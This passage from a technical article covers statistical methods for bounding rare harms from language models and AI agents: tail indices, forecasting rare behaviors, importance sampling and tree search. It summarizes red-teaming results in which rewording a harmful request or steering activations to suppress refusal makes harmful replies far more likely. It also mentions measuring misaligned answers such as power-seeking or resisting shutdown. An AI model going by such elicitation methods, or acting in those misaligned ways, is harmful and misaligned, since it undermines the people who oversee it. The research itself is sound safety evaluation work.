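The loss of 1,000 in the running example is invented. Measurements of real AI systems might show whether such losses occur, and might justify a value for the cap B or the second moment v. Public data on money lost by AI agents are too sparse to do either. Researchers have better data on the toxicity of chatbot replies and on how the probability of a harmful reply varies between prompts, but even with these data an analyst can easily mistake a light tail for a heavy one.

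### The tail index

Statisticians describe the heaviness of a tail by its tail index, ξ (xi). To estimate it, they choose a high threshold u and study only the losses above it. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which these losses exceed u approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. In that distribution, a loss above u exceeds it by more than y with probability

(1 + ξy/τ)^(−1/ξ)

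where τ sets the scale. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/τ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u − τ/ξ. If ξ is positive, losses have no maximum, and for large y the probability falls in proportion to y^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is positive, the average of the loss raised to the power p is finite only if p is below 1/ξ. The variance is therefore infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, so no finite upper bound on the mean loss can be correct in that case. At ξ = 0.6, for example, Maurer's inequality can't be used because it requires a finite v, but the bounds for infinite variance still apply with p below 1.67.

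Small errors in ξ matter most when ξ is just below 1. The average excess over the threshold is τ/(1 − ξ), so it doubles from 10τ to 20τ as ξ rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

The usual estimates of ξ and τ are the values that make the observed excesses most probable. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the ξ estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k when k is large. Suppose an evaluator has 20 harmful runs and assumes that the generalized Pareto distribution describes every loss above zero. By this formula, the estimate of ξ would have to be below about −0.05 to reject a ξ of 0.5 at the 5% level.

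The fit to the clean sample would mislead the evaluator into concluding that no loss can exceed 1. All 20 harmful runs in that sample have a loss of 1, so with a threshold of zero and ξ restricted to at least −1, the best fit is a uniform distribution that ends at 1.

### A heavy tail that disappeared

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ reveals differences between language models that the mean and the tail average miss. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

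Before these runs, Zhou set the conditions for accepting a difference in ξ. The two models had to be nearly equal in mean and tail average, and each needed at least 500 scores above the threshold. The generalized Pareto distribution had to fit both sets of scores, and both estimates of ξ had to stay stable when the threshold moved slightly. The estimates had to differ by more than 0.10, and their confidence intervals could not overlap.

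With 30,000 prompts, adding random noise to the inputs of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, barely changed the estimated ξ, which was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it. A pilot with 2,000 prompts had seemed to show a large effect, with estimates of 0.69 and 0.97. The pilot's threshold was the 95th percentile, which left only 100 scores above it in each condition. A goodness-of-fit test rejected neither of the pilot's fits.

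The pilot result was well within sampling error. With 100 scores above the threshold, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.26. With 1,500 scores it is still 0.07, so even the larger experiment cannot rule out an effect of 0.1.

Zhou derives the required sample size from the same standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ with a two-sided 5% test, each model needs at least

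k ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

scores above the threshold. For ξ near zero and Δ = 0.10, that is about 1,570 scores, or 31,400 prompts with a threshold at the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Heavier tails also need more data: at ξ = 0.9, the formula requires about 5,700 scores for a difference of 0.10. If only 2% of an agent's runs are harmful, as in the running example, even 1,570 harmful runs would take 78,500 runs.

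These figures are minimums. In Zhou's simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, a true difference of 0.15 met all the conditions about 90% of the time. A true difference of 0.10 met them less than half the time, because about half of its estimates fell below the 0.10 cutoff.

The main experiment produced a second false alarm when all four models' scores appeared to have very heavy tails on the original scale from 0 to 1. The heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit.

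| Model | ξ on the original scale (95th percentile) | ξ on the logit scale (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1.210 | −0.179 |

Taken literally, the estimates on the original scale imply an infinite variance for every model and an infinite mean for Mistral-Nemo, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of these four fits but none on the logit scale. When Zhou raised the threshold on the original scale to the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its highest scores lay just below 1.

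The choice of threshold caused a third false alarm. On the logit scale, with the threshold at the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and this difference met every condition except stability. Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.17 across thresholds, so an analyst who reported only the 97th-percentile result would have mistaken noise for a real difference.

In the final comparison, none of the six pairs of models met all the conditions. Five pairs differed too much in mean or tail average to qualify. The sixth had a difference in ξ of 0.095, just below the cutoff, and its confidence intervals overlapped. With only one eligible pair, the experiment does not establish whether models with similar averages can have different tails.

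Zhou also tried a score with no maximum, which rose as the probability another language model assigned to a completion fell. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any of the models' scores. Many of the highest scores went to code fragments, boilerplate and stray end markers, which have little in common with ordinary text. An agent's minor and extreme losses could likewise have different causes.

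### What a bounded score can hide

A toxicity score has a known maximum, so Gaffke's method can bound its average without estimating ξ. The harm the score represents may still have a heavy tail. Three of Mistral-Nemo's completions were a fictional death threat, a rant about a football club and a quoted argument between passengers. Detoxify scored all three between 0.995 and 0.998, although their consequences in real use could differ greatly.

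Measuring ξ on the logit scale does not establish how heavy the tails are either, because ξ depends on the scale. For small scores, the logit is almost the logarithm of the score, and if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a power-law tail. This probably explains much of the apparent heavy tail on the original scale, where most scores were tiny and the average for Qwen2.5-3B was below 0.003.

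Suppose the damage in dollars is proportional to s/(1 − s), where s is the score, and the logit of s has an exponential tail with an average excess of 1. The damage then has a tail shape parameter ξ of 1 and an infinite mean, even though the logit has a light tail and the score never exceeds 1. An evaluator who wants to bound financial harm therefore has to estimate the tail of the dollar damage.

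### How harm probabilities vary between prompts

The probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully also has a maximum of 1, but it can vary enormously between prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

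More sampling also changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more after 1,000 replies per request.

The researchers then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, generally without changing their meaning. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version with a sampling method that makes rare replies more common. Many rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for one request that asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

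| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The last column gives the highest of 25 estimates, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. But ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each version, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the most harmful rewordings.

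Such variation can make a test that relies on one wording unreliable. Suppose users choose equally often among 26 wordings of a request. One wording produces harm with probability 19%, and each of the others with probability one in a million, so the overall harm rate is 0.73%. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and collects 1,000 replies to it has a 96% chance of picking one of the other 25. In that case the Clopper-Pearson upper bound will almost always be 0.3%, less than half the true rate. The bound therefore covers the true rate only about 4% of the time.

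The bound fails because the 1,000 replies are not independent samples of what users would experience. If the evaluator draws a new wording for every reply, the replies are independent, about seven are harmful on average, and the bound has 95% coverage.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether results from some prompts can predict the risk from others. If F is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the formula closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a favorable test, because a random split places rewordings of the same request in both groups. The estimated F also treats any harm probability above the highest in the first group as impossible.

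### Extrapolating to deployment

To predict probabilities higher than any in the test, an evaluator has to assume a shape for the tail. Anthropic does this in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. For each prompt with harm probability p, the method computes the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to ξ = 0 on this scale. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ then falls in a straight line as ψ increases. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer prompts.

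In terms of the original probabilities, the assumption is that −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is 10^(−8) among 100 prompts and 10^(−4) among 1,000. Using ten times as many prompts halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10^(−2) for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1) for 100,000.

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude without refusal training generated 100,000 prompts meant to elicit instructions. The researchers measured the probability that a model would reply with a specific harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than sampling thousands of replies. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

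The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. In the Anthropic summary's example, which extrapolates from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

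The direction of the error also matters for a safety evaluation. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they cannot serve as 95% upper bounds, although the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The paper gives no uncertainty estimates and lists them as future work.

Forecasts were more accurate in some other experiments. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. Its forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the test extended to at most 10,000 prompts and could not measure very small probabilities.

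Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

All of these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. In real use, attackers can change their prompts after seeing which ones fail. The experiments also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation. A developer who extrapolates from 1,000 prompts to a billion has to assume that the straight line holds over six orders of magnitude. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only the probability of a harmful reply, not the damage it causes.

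### Incident records and insurance claims

Public records of AI incidents rarely include an estimate of the size of the damage. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't show how much worse one level is than the next, so they can't be used to estimate a tail index.

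The share of harm from the worst incidents depends on how an analyst converts ratings to losses. If the ratings are used as the losses, the ten worst incidents add up to 50, compared with 1,166 for the incidents rated 1. If each level instead represents ten times the loss of the level below, the ten worst add up to 100,000, while the incidents rated 1 still add up to 1,166.

Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are distributed over the severity levels. High concentration on this measure is not evidence of a heavy tail, because incidents can be concentrated at the low levels. Environmental harm has the highest concentration of the ten categories, but its direct ratings are the least severe because nearly all its incidents are rated low.

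Other sources add little on financial losses. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures of language model applications, includes only two cases where financial loss was the main harm to the organization using the system. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 10,037 public cyber incidents to check its categories of loss, but explicitly does not estimate how often AI agents would cause insurance claims. Incident collections omit harmless runs, so they cannot be used to calculate a harm rate, and they probably overrepresent failures that attracted attention.

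*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that losses from AI agents could become heavy tailed if developers do little to control extreme risks. It contrasts a 2022 case, in which an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, with more recent wrongful death lawsuits. Insurers have reason to worry about this possibility because, if a single loss can exceed all the others in a portfolio, selling more policies may add more risk than premium income. The argument concerns possible losses rather than measured ones.

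The closest numerical evidence comes from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) identified more than 150 events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They fitted a power law to the number of victims per event, weighted by the volume of claims in each year. Under this fit, the probability that an event has more than x victims falls as x^(−0.74), so events ten times as large are 5.5 times as rare. The corresponding ξ is 1.35, so the mean would be infinite if events had no maximum size.

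Real events have a maximum size, but with such a tail the mean depends heavily on that maximum. Raising a high maximum tenfold would nearly double the mean. The number of victims is also only a proxy for money lost. If the loss grows as the number of victims to the power a, its tail index is 1.35a, so the mean loss is finite if a is below 0.74 and the variance is finite if a is below 0.37. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that a may be below 1.

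A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law, but a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance, fitted about as well, so the data do not establish that the power law is correct. Extrapolation was also very uncertain. The researchers estimated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would occur about once in 206 years, but the estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years across resamples.

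Losses from attacks on decentralized finance, which runs financial services as programs on a blockchain, are also highly concentrated. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that emergency intervention might have reduced. The paper treats a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation that the losses follow a power law, but in a goodness-of-fit test, such a small p-value is evidence against a power law. The fitted exponent is therefore not a reliable guide to larger losses.

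These findings make it unwise to assume a light tail for an agent that handles money or has access to many companies' systems. They do not justify a particular v for such an agent, because they concern different causes of loss and count whole incidents instead of runs.

### A theoretical case for heavy tails

With so little data, a theory of how failures arise might help. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes a simple model in which one randomly varying number describes an AI system's conditions, such as its computing resources or the intensity of an attack. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss unless this number exceeds a critical value, in which case the system jumps to a different state and the loss may be very large.

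This mechanism can produce a heavy tail from ordinary variation in the conditions. Let d be the distance above the critical value, and suppose that the loss is d^(−q). The loss exceeds y only if d is less than y^(−1/q). If the conditions are spread evenly near the critical value, the probability of this is proportional to y^(−1/q), which is a Pareto tail with ξ = q. For q = 1/2, a loss above 10 requires d to be below 0.01 and a loss above 100 requires d to be below 0.0001, so a loss above 100 is only 100 times as rare as a loss above 10. The variance is infinite in this case.

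The result depends on the loss growing without limit near the critical value. In Perrier's main example, a fold, the system's displacement grows as √d instead, so large losses require conditions far beyond the critical value. A loss that is a power of the displacement has a positive ξ only if the conditions do. If the conditions are normally or exponentially distributed, every moment of the loss is finite.

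Perrier's theorem does not separate these cases correctly. It assumes that a loss exceeds y exactly when conditions exceed the critical value by more than some margin, and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. In the fold example, the margin instead grows with y. When the loss is largest near the critical value, the margin does shrink, but the extreme losses come from conditions within it.

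The model is also not supported by data, and Perrier does not identify the controlling number or its critical value for any real AI system. An evaluator who knew both could use harmless runs to estimate how often conditions come close to the critical value, which would give some information about disasters that did not occur during testing. Until someone can measure both, the model gives no value of ξ, and the evaluator must justify a cap or a moment limit another way.

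## Importance sampling and heavy-tailed weights

An evaluator who can't justify a cap or a moment limit can try to sample disasters more often. In importance sampling, the evaluator takes samples from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. A good proposal shortens the tail of the losses, but a bad one can create a heavy tail even when the evaluator only records whether each reply was harmful.

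### How the correction works

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives reply x, and let q(x) be the probability that the proposal gives it. The evaluator samples replies from the proposal and multiplies the loss of each one by its weight:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it generates, so an evaluator with full access to both models can compute p(x) and q(x) for any reply. The average weighted loss over the proposal's replies is

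Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × loss(x) = Σ p(x) × loss(x)

The right-hand side is the tested model's mean loss, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated evaluations. This holds only if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can. Otherwise, the estimate is too low on average.

Suppose the tested model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and the proposal gives it half the time. The weight of that reply is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Each sample from the proposal counts as 0.0002 if it is the harmful reply and as zero otherwise, so the expected average is 0.0001, the tested model's harm rate. With 500 samples, the standard error is about 4.5% of the harm rate. An evaluator who took 500 samples from the tested model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm, and would need about 5 million samples to get the same standard error.

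The method also works for losses of different sizes. Suppose a second agent causes the running example's loss of 1,000 in 5% of its runs instead of 0.05%, and the loss of 1 as often as before. Each disaster has a weight of 0.01, so it counts as a loss of 10. The mean is still 0.05 × 10 + 0.0195 = 0.5195, but the second moment falls from 500 to 5. A test of 1,000 runs contains about 50 disasters, and Maurer's inequality gives a typical upper bound of 0.69 if the evaluator knows the new second moment. Without importance sampling, the inequality gave a bound of 1.75 for the clean sample.

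The ideal proposal for a yes/no harm gives only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. Every weight then equals the harm rate, so one sample gives that rate exactly. Building this proposal would require knowing all the harmful replies in advance, so evaluators have to approximate it.

### Results on language models

Angell and colleagues made their proposals by altering the internal activations of each tested model so that it refused less often, and blending its choices with those of the unaltered model. A stronger alteration produces harmful replies more often but also makes the weights more variable. They compared settings on 10% of the requests and used the best one for all the requests.

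The tested models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier, the researchers drew 1,000 replies from the proposal and compared the estimate with the harm rate among 10,000 replies from the tested model. Most estimates agreed well with that rate. Overall, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

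A second experiment measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts) in two of the models, with 20 questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the fault was rare.

The comparison is less informative for the smallest probabilities because the researchers left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful reply. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, a direct sample of 10,000 replies has only a 10% chance of containing a harmful one, and any sample that does gives an estimate at least ten times too high. Even with ten harmful replies in 10,000, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

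Angell and colleagues give no confidence bounds for their estimates, and Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates have no guarantee of accuracy. The importance weights make such a guarantee hard to obtain.

### How a yes/no harm becomes heavy tailed

When replies are weighted, a harmful reply counts as w(x) instead of 1, and w(x) can vary enormously between replies. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore no longer applies, and the evaluator has to bound the mean of a loss that varies in size.

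The next table describes a proposal that makes one familiar kind of harmful reply a million times as common as it is under the tested model, and another kind only a thousand times as common. Within each kind, all replies have the same weight.

| Reply | Probability under the proposal | Probability under the tested model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.98 | Nearly 1 | 1.02 |
| Familiar harm | 0.0195 | 0.0000000195 | 0.000001 |
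| Other harm | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |

Multiplying the weighted results by a million gives losses of 0, 1 and 1,000, with the same probabilities as in the running example. The tested model's harm rate is 0.52 in a million. If 1,000 replies include 20 familiar harms and none of the other kind, the normal 95% bound is only about one-nineteenth of the true rate, as with the clean sample.

In this example, every weight on a harmful reply is far below 1, and the proposal makes both kinds of harm much more common. The tail is heavy because the increase is uneven. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give an infinite variance.

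Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate how many samples the method needs. For a rare harm, the number is roughly e^L, where L is the average of

ln(p(x)/(harm rate × q(x)))

over the harmful replies that the tested model would give. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example L is 7.3, so the evaluator needs on the order of 1,500 samples. But an evaluator who had seen only the familiar kind of harm would calculate about 50 and conclude that 1,000 samples were plenty.

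Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that a small estimated variance is not evidence that an estimate is accurate. In one simulation, each sample was 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They estimated a quantity whose true value was 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even when the error was much larger.

They suggest checking instead what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, and accepting the sample size if this share is, for example, below 1% on average. They acknowledge that the check can fail when one rare value has a huge weight. It also fails in the example, where a sample with only familiar harms passes because its largest weight, which belongs to a harmless reply, is about 0.1% of the total. Another common check is whether the weights average 1, as they should in theory.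 The missing replies would change that average by only 0.5 in a million, so the average also looks correct without them.

### Mixing in the tested model

The evaluator can limit the weights by including the tested model in the proposal, which Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls a defensive mixture. For each reply, the evaluator uses the tested model with probability a and the original proposal otherwise. The combined probability of reply x is

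a × p(x) + (1 − a) × q(x)

The mixture gives each reply x a probability of at least a × p(x), so the reply's weight is at most 1/a. When the original proposal is good, the mixture is only slightly worse, because it raises a reply's weight by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a), which is an 11% increase for a = 0.1.

If the two models are instead mixed token by token, each next-token probability is at least *a* times the tested model's. These factors multiply over *T* tokens, so the cap on the weight is *a*^(−*T*).

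| Share a of the tested model | Cap, whole replies | Cap, 10 tokens | Cap, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 billion | 10^100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 38,000 |

Angell and colleagues mix token by token. They also consider letting the tested model take over after a set number of tokens, so that only the earlier tokens affect the weight. If it takes over after ten tokens, the cap on the weight is the same as for a ten-token reply, however long the full reply is.

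With a known cap, the evaluator can use Gaffke's method, betting or an empirical Bernstein bound. But a cap of 1/a does not give a better guarantee than direct sampling. Suppose a is 0.1 and any harmful replies among the 1,000 have negligible weight. Gaffke's bound on the harm rate is then about 10 × 0.00299, or 3%. Direct sampling would give a bound of 3% after 100 harmless replies and 0.3% after 1,000. The original proposal might never produce the harmful replies that matter most, so only the 100 or so replies from the tested model provide firm evidence against them.

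A much lower cap would give a much better bound. If the evaluator could prove that no harmful reply has a weight above 0.001, Gaffke's bound for the sample with 20 familiar harms would be 3 in a million. But the evaluator would have to show that the proposal makes every possible harmful reply at least a thousand times as common, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

A limit on the second moment would also be enough, because weighted harms cannot be negative and Maurer's inequality therefore applies to them. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) relies on the same asymmetry for weighted rewards and advises against two-sided inequalities for them. For a weighted yes/no harm, the second moment is

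v = harm rate × average weight of the tested model's harmful replies

The average is over replies that the tested model would give, and the evaluator has too few of those. Mixing whole replies guarantees only that v is at most the harm rate divided by a.

### Truncating the weights

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, met this problem earlier in off-policy evaluation. This means predicting how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would perform, using only records of an old one. The old policy serves as the proposal, and the weight of a record is the product of the ratios for all the actions in it. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, point out that if the old policy's action probabilities can be as low as 0.1, ten actions are enough to produce a weight on the order of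 10 billion.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared several bounds on such data. The test problem was a simplified version of "mountain car", in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The comparison used 100,000 simulated attempts of up to 20 steps each, with the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A weighted reward could exceed a billion in theory, but the largest one observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

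| Method | 95% lower bound on the average reward |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, truncated weights | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless because the true average cannot be negative. Both depend on the largest possible value, while Anderson's lower bound depends only on the largest observed one. Thomas and colleagues capped every weighted reward at a threshold and then applied Maurer and Pontil's formula. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The best threshold in this case was about 100.

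The threshold must not depend on the data used for the bound, so they chose it using one-twentieth of the records and computed the bound from the rest. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) describes choosing the threshold as a hard problem without good practical solutions.

In a second test, on simulated advertising data, 2 million records were enough to show with 95% confidence that a new policy was better than the existing one. The lower bound on the new policy's expected clicks per user was 0.077, compared with about 0.0765 for the existing policy. Hoeffding's lower bound never rose above −22.

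As with clipped losses, an upper bound on the truncated mean does not bound the true mean harm. Chandak and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the largest possible value before weighting, which moves the long tail from high values to low ones. For a yes/no harm, this is equivalent to measuring how often the tested model is harmless. The evaluator finds a lower bound on that probability, truncating the weights if necessary, and subtracts it from 1 to get an upper bound on the probability of harm.

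The resulting upper bound on harm is valid without any cap on the weights, but it is far too loose for rare harms. In the example with two kinds of harmful reply, suppose the evaluator truncates the weights at 1.02, the weight of a harmless reply. A sample with 20 familiar harms then gives an upper bound of about 0.9%, although the true harm rate is 0.52 in a million. Almost all of the 0.9% comes from uncertainty about how often the proposal produces harmless replies. Direct sampling would give a tighter bound of 0.3% after 1,000 harmless replies.

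### Probabilities too small to check

Angell and colleagues estimate, for example, that Phi-4 has a 5 × 10^(−12) probability of answering a demeaning request harmfully. If this estimate is correct, a direct test would need about 200 billion replies on average to produce one harmful answer. A sample of 10,000 harmless replies gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is 60 million times the estimate. Such a sample would look the same whether the true probability was 5 × 10^(−12) or 1 in a million.

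An error of that size is possible if the proposal misses an important kind of harmful reply. Suppose the tested model gives some unusual harmful answer once in a million times, and the proposal gives it once in 10,000 times. A sample of 500 replies from the proposal has a 95% chance of missing it. The estimate could then be 5 × 10^(−12) even though the true probability is 200,000 times as high. The estimate for the same request is exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, but this is not evidence that harm is impossible.

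Trying proposals that misbehave in different ways can expose such errors. If one gives a much higher estimate than another, the lower estimate has probably missed rare replies, which usually makes a weighted estimate too low. Agreement between proposals is weaker evidence, since they may all miss the same replies. By Markov's inequality, one-twentieth of any single estimate is a valid 95% lower bound, as it is for the plain average.

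The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers catastrophes so rare that even billions of samples might not contain one. It proposes estimating their probability from a network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. In the experiments it reports, these methods did not outperform importance sampling.

### Certain lower bounds from a search

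Nazeri and colleagues avoid random weights by searching the tree of possible replies to one prompt, in which each branch is a possible next token. Their program concentrates on branches that seem likely to lead to harm. When it finds a harmful reply or the harmful beginning of one, it adds the probability of that branch to a running total. Because these branches do not overlap, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, provided that the classifier labels replies correctly. The total is therefore a lower bound with no failure probability, unlike a 95% confidence bound.

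The search is useful when direct sampling finds nothing. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, direct sampling gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of harm, while the search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The search can also reveal how a failure starts. In one case, it found an unlikely first token after which the model answered harmfully, which could help a developer correct the model.

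The total cannot serve as an upper bound because it leaves out every harmful reply that the search did not find, and those replies can account for almost all of the probability of harm. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank, 8.6% of the directly sampled replies were harmful at one setting (95% interval 2.4% to 20.7%). The search, with the same budget of 1,000 tokens, gave a lower bound of 4 in a billion. In another experiment, 10% of sampled replies were harmful and the search's total was below 10^(−15).

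These gaps arise because a model can express the same harmful content in very many ways, each with a tiny probability. Direct sampling needs to draw only a few of them to show that harm is common, while the search has to find them one by one and add up their probabilities. To give an upper bound, the search would instead have to add up the probabilities of harmless replies and count everything unexplored as harmful. With replies of up to 128 tokens, a search of 1,000 tokens would usually leave nearly all of the probability unexplored, so the upper bound would be close to 100%.

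## Sample sizes and coverage compared

For the clean sample, the 95% upper bound on the mean loss ranges from 0.027 to 38.72, depending on the method and on what the evaluator knows about the tail. The true mean loss is 0.5195.

| Method | What the evaluator must know | Clean sample | One-disaster sample | Coverage guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Nothing | 0.027 | 2.67 | No |
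| Percentile bootstrap | Nothing | 0.028 | 3.02 | No |
| Hoeffding, Anderson | Cap | 38.72 | 39.72 | Yes |
| Maurer and Pontil (empirical Bernstein) | Cap | 8.65 | 12.35 | Yes |
| Betting | Cap | 4.0 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Two severity bands | Cap | 3.71 | 5.59 | Yes |
| Stringer | Cap | 3.02 | 4.76 | Only in large samples |
| Gaffke | Cap | 3.01 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Bernstein | Cap and variance | 2.75 | 3.75 | Yes |
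| Median of means, textbook margin | Variance | 7.1 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Median of means, sharpest margin | Variance | 4.9 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Cantelli | Variance | 3.10 | 4.10 | Yes |
| Catoni-style sequence | Variance | 2.60 | 3.06 | Yes, at any stopping time |
| Catoni | Variance | 1.76 | 2.43 | Yes |
| Plain average, Maurer | Second moment | 1.75 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Plain average, Pinelis | Second moment | 1.28 | 2.54 | Yes |

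The guarantees hold only if the cap, variance or second moment is correct. If it is, every bound that uses one of these values always covers this agent's true mean at 1,000 runs, while the normal approximation and the bootstrap cover it in only about 39% of evaluations.

An evaluator who knows only the cap gains most by replacing Hoeffding's formula with Gaffke's method, which lowers the clean-sample bound from 38.72 to 3.01. After that, knowing more about the tail helps more than improving the formula. No valid method that uses only the cap can give a bound much below 3, but an evaluator who also knows the second moment can report 1.28.

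### Runs needed for a margin of 0.5

Suppose the evaluator wants a 95% bound that lies at most 0.5 above the estimated mean loss. This is still a wide margin, about as large as the true mean loss itself. For the plain average with a known second moment, Maurer's inequality gives

n = 2v ln(1/δ)/0.5² = 2 × 500.02 × 2.996/0.25 ≈ 12,000 runs

Catoni's estimator needs the same number of runs. The median of means needs about 190,000 with the textbook constant of 32 from Lugosi and Mendelson. Hoeffding's inequality needs B² ln(1/δ)/(2 × 0.5²), or about 6 million. Maurer and Pontil's formula needs about 42,000 if the sample standard deviation is close to the true one.

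Gaffke's method also needs about 12,000 runs, although it uses only the cap. A test of that length contains, on average, six losses of 1,000, and with exactly six, Gaffke's bound is 0.49 above the sample average. Knowing the second moment lowered the bound considerably with 1,000 runs, but it helps less with 12,000 because the sample usually contains enough disasters to show how variable the losses are.

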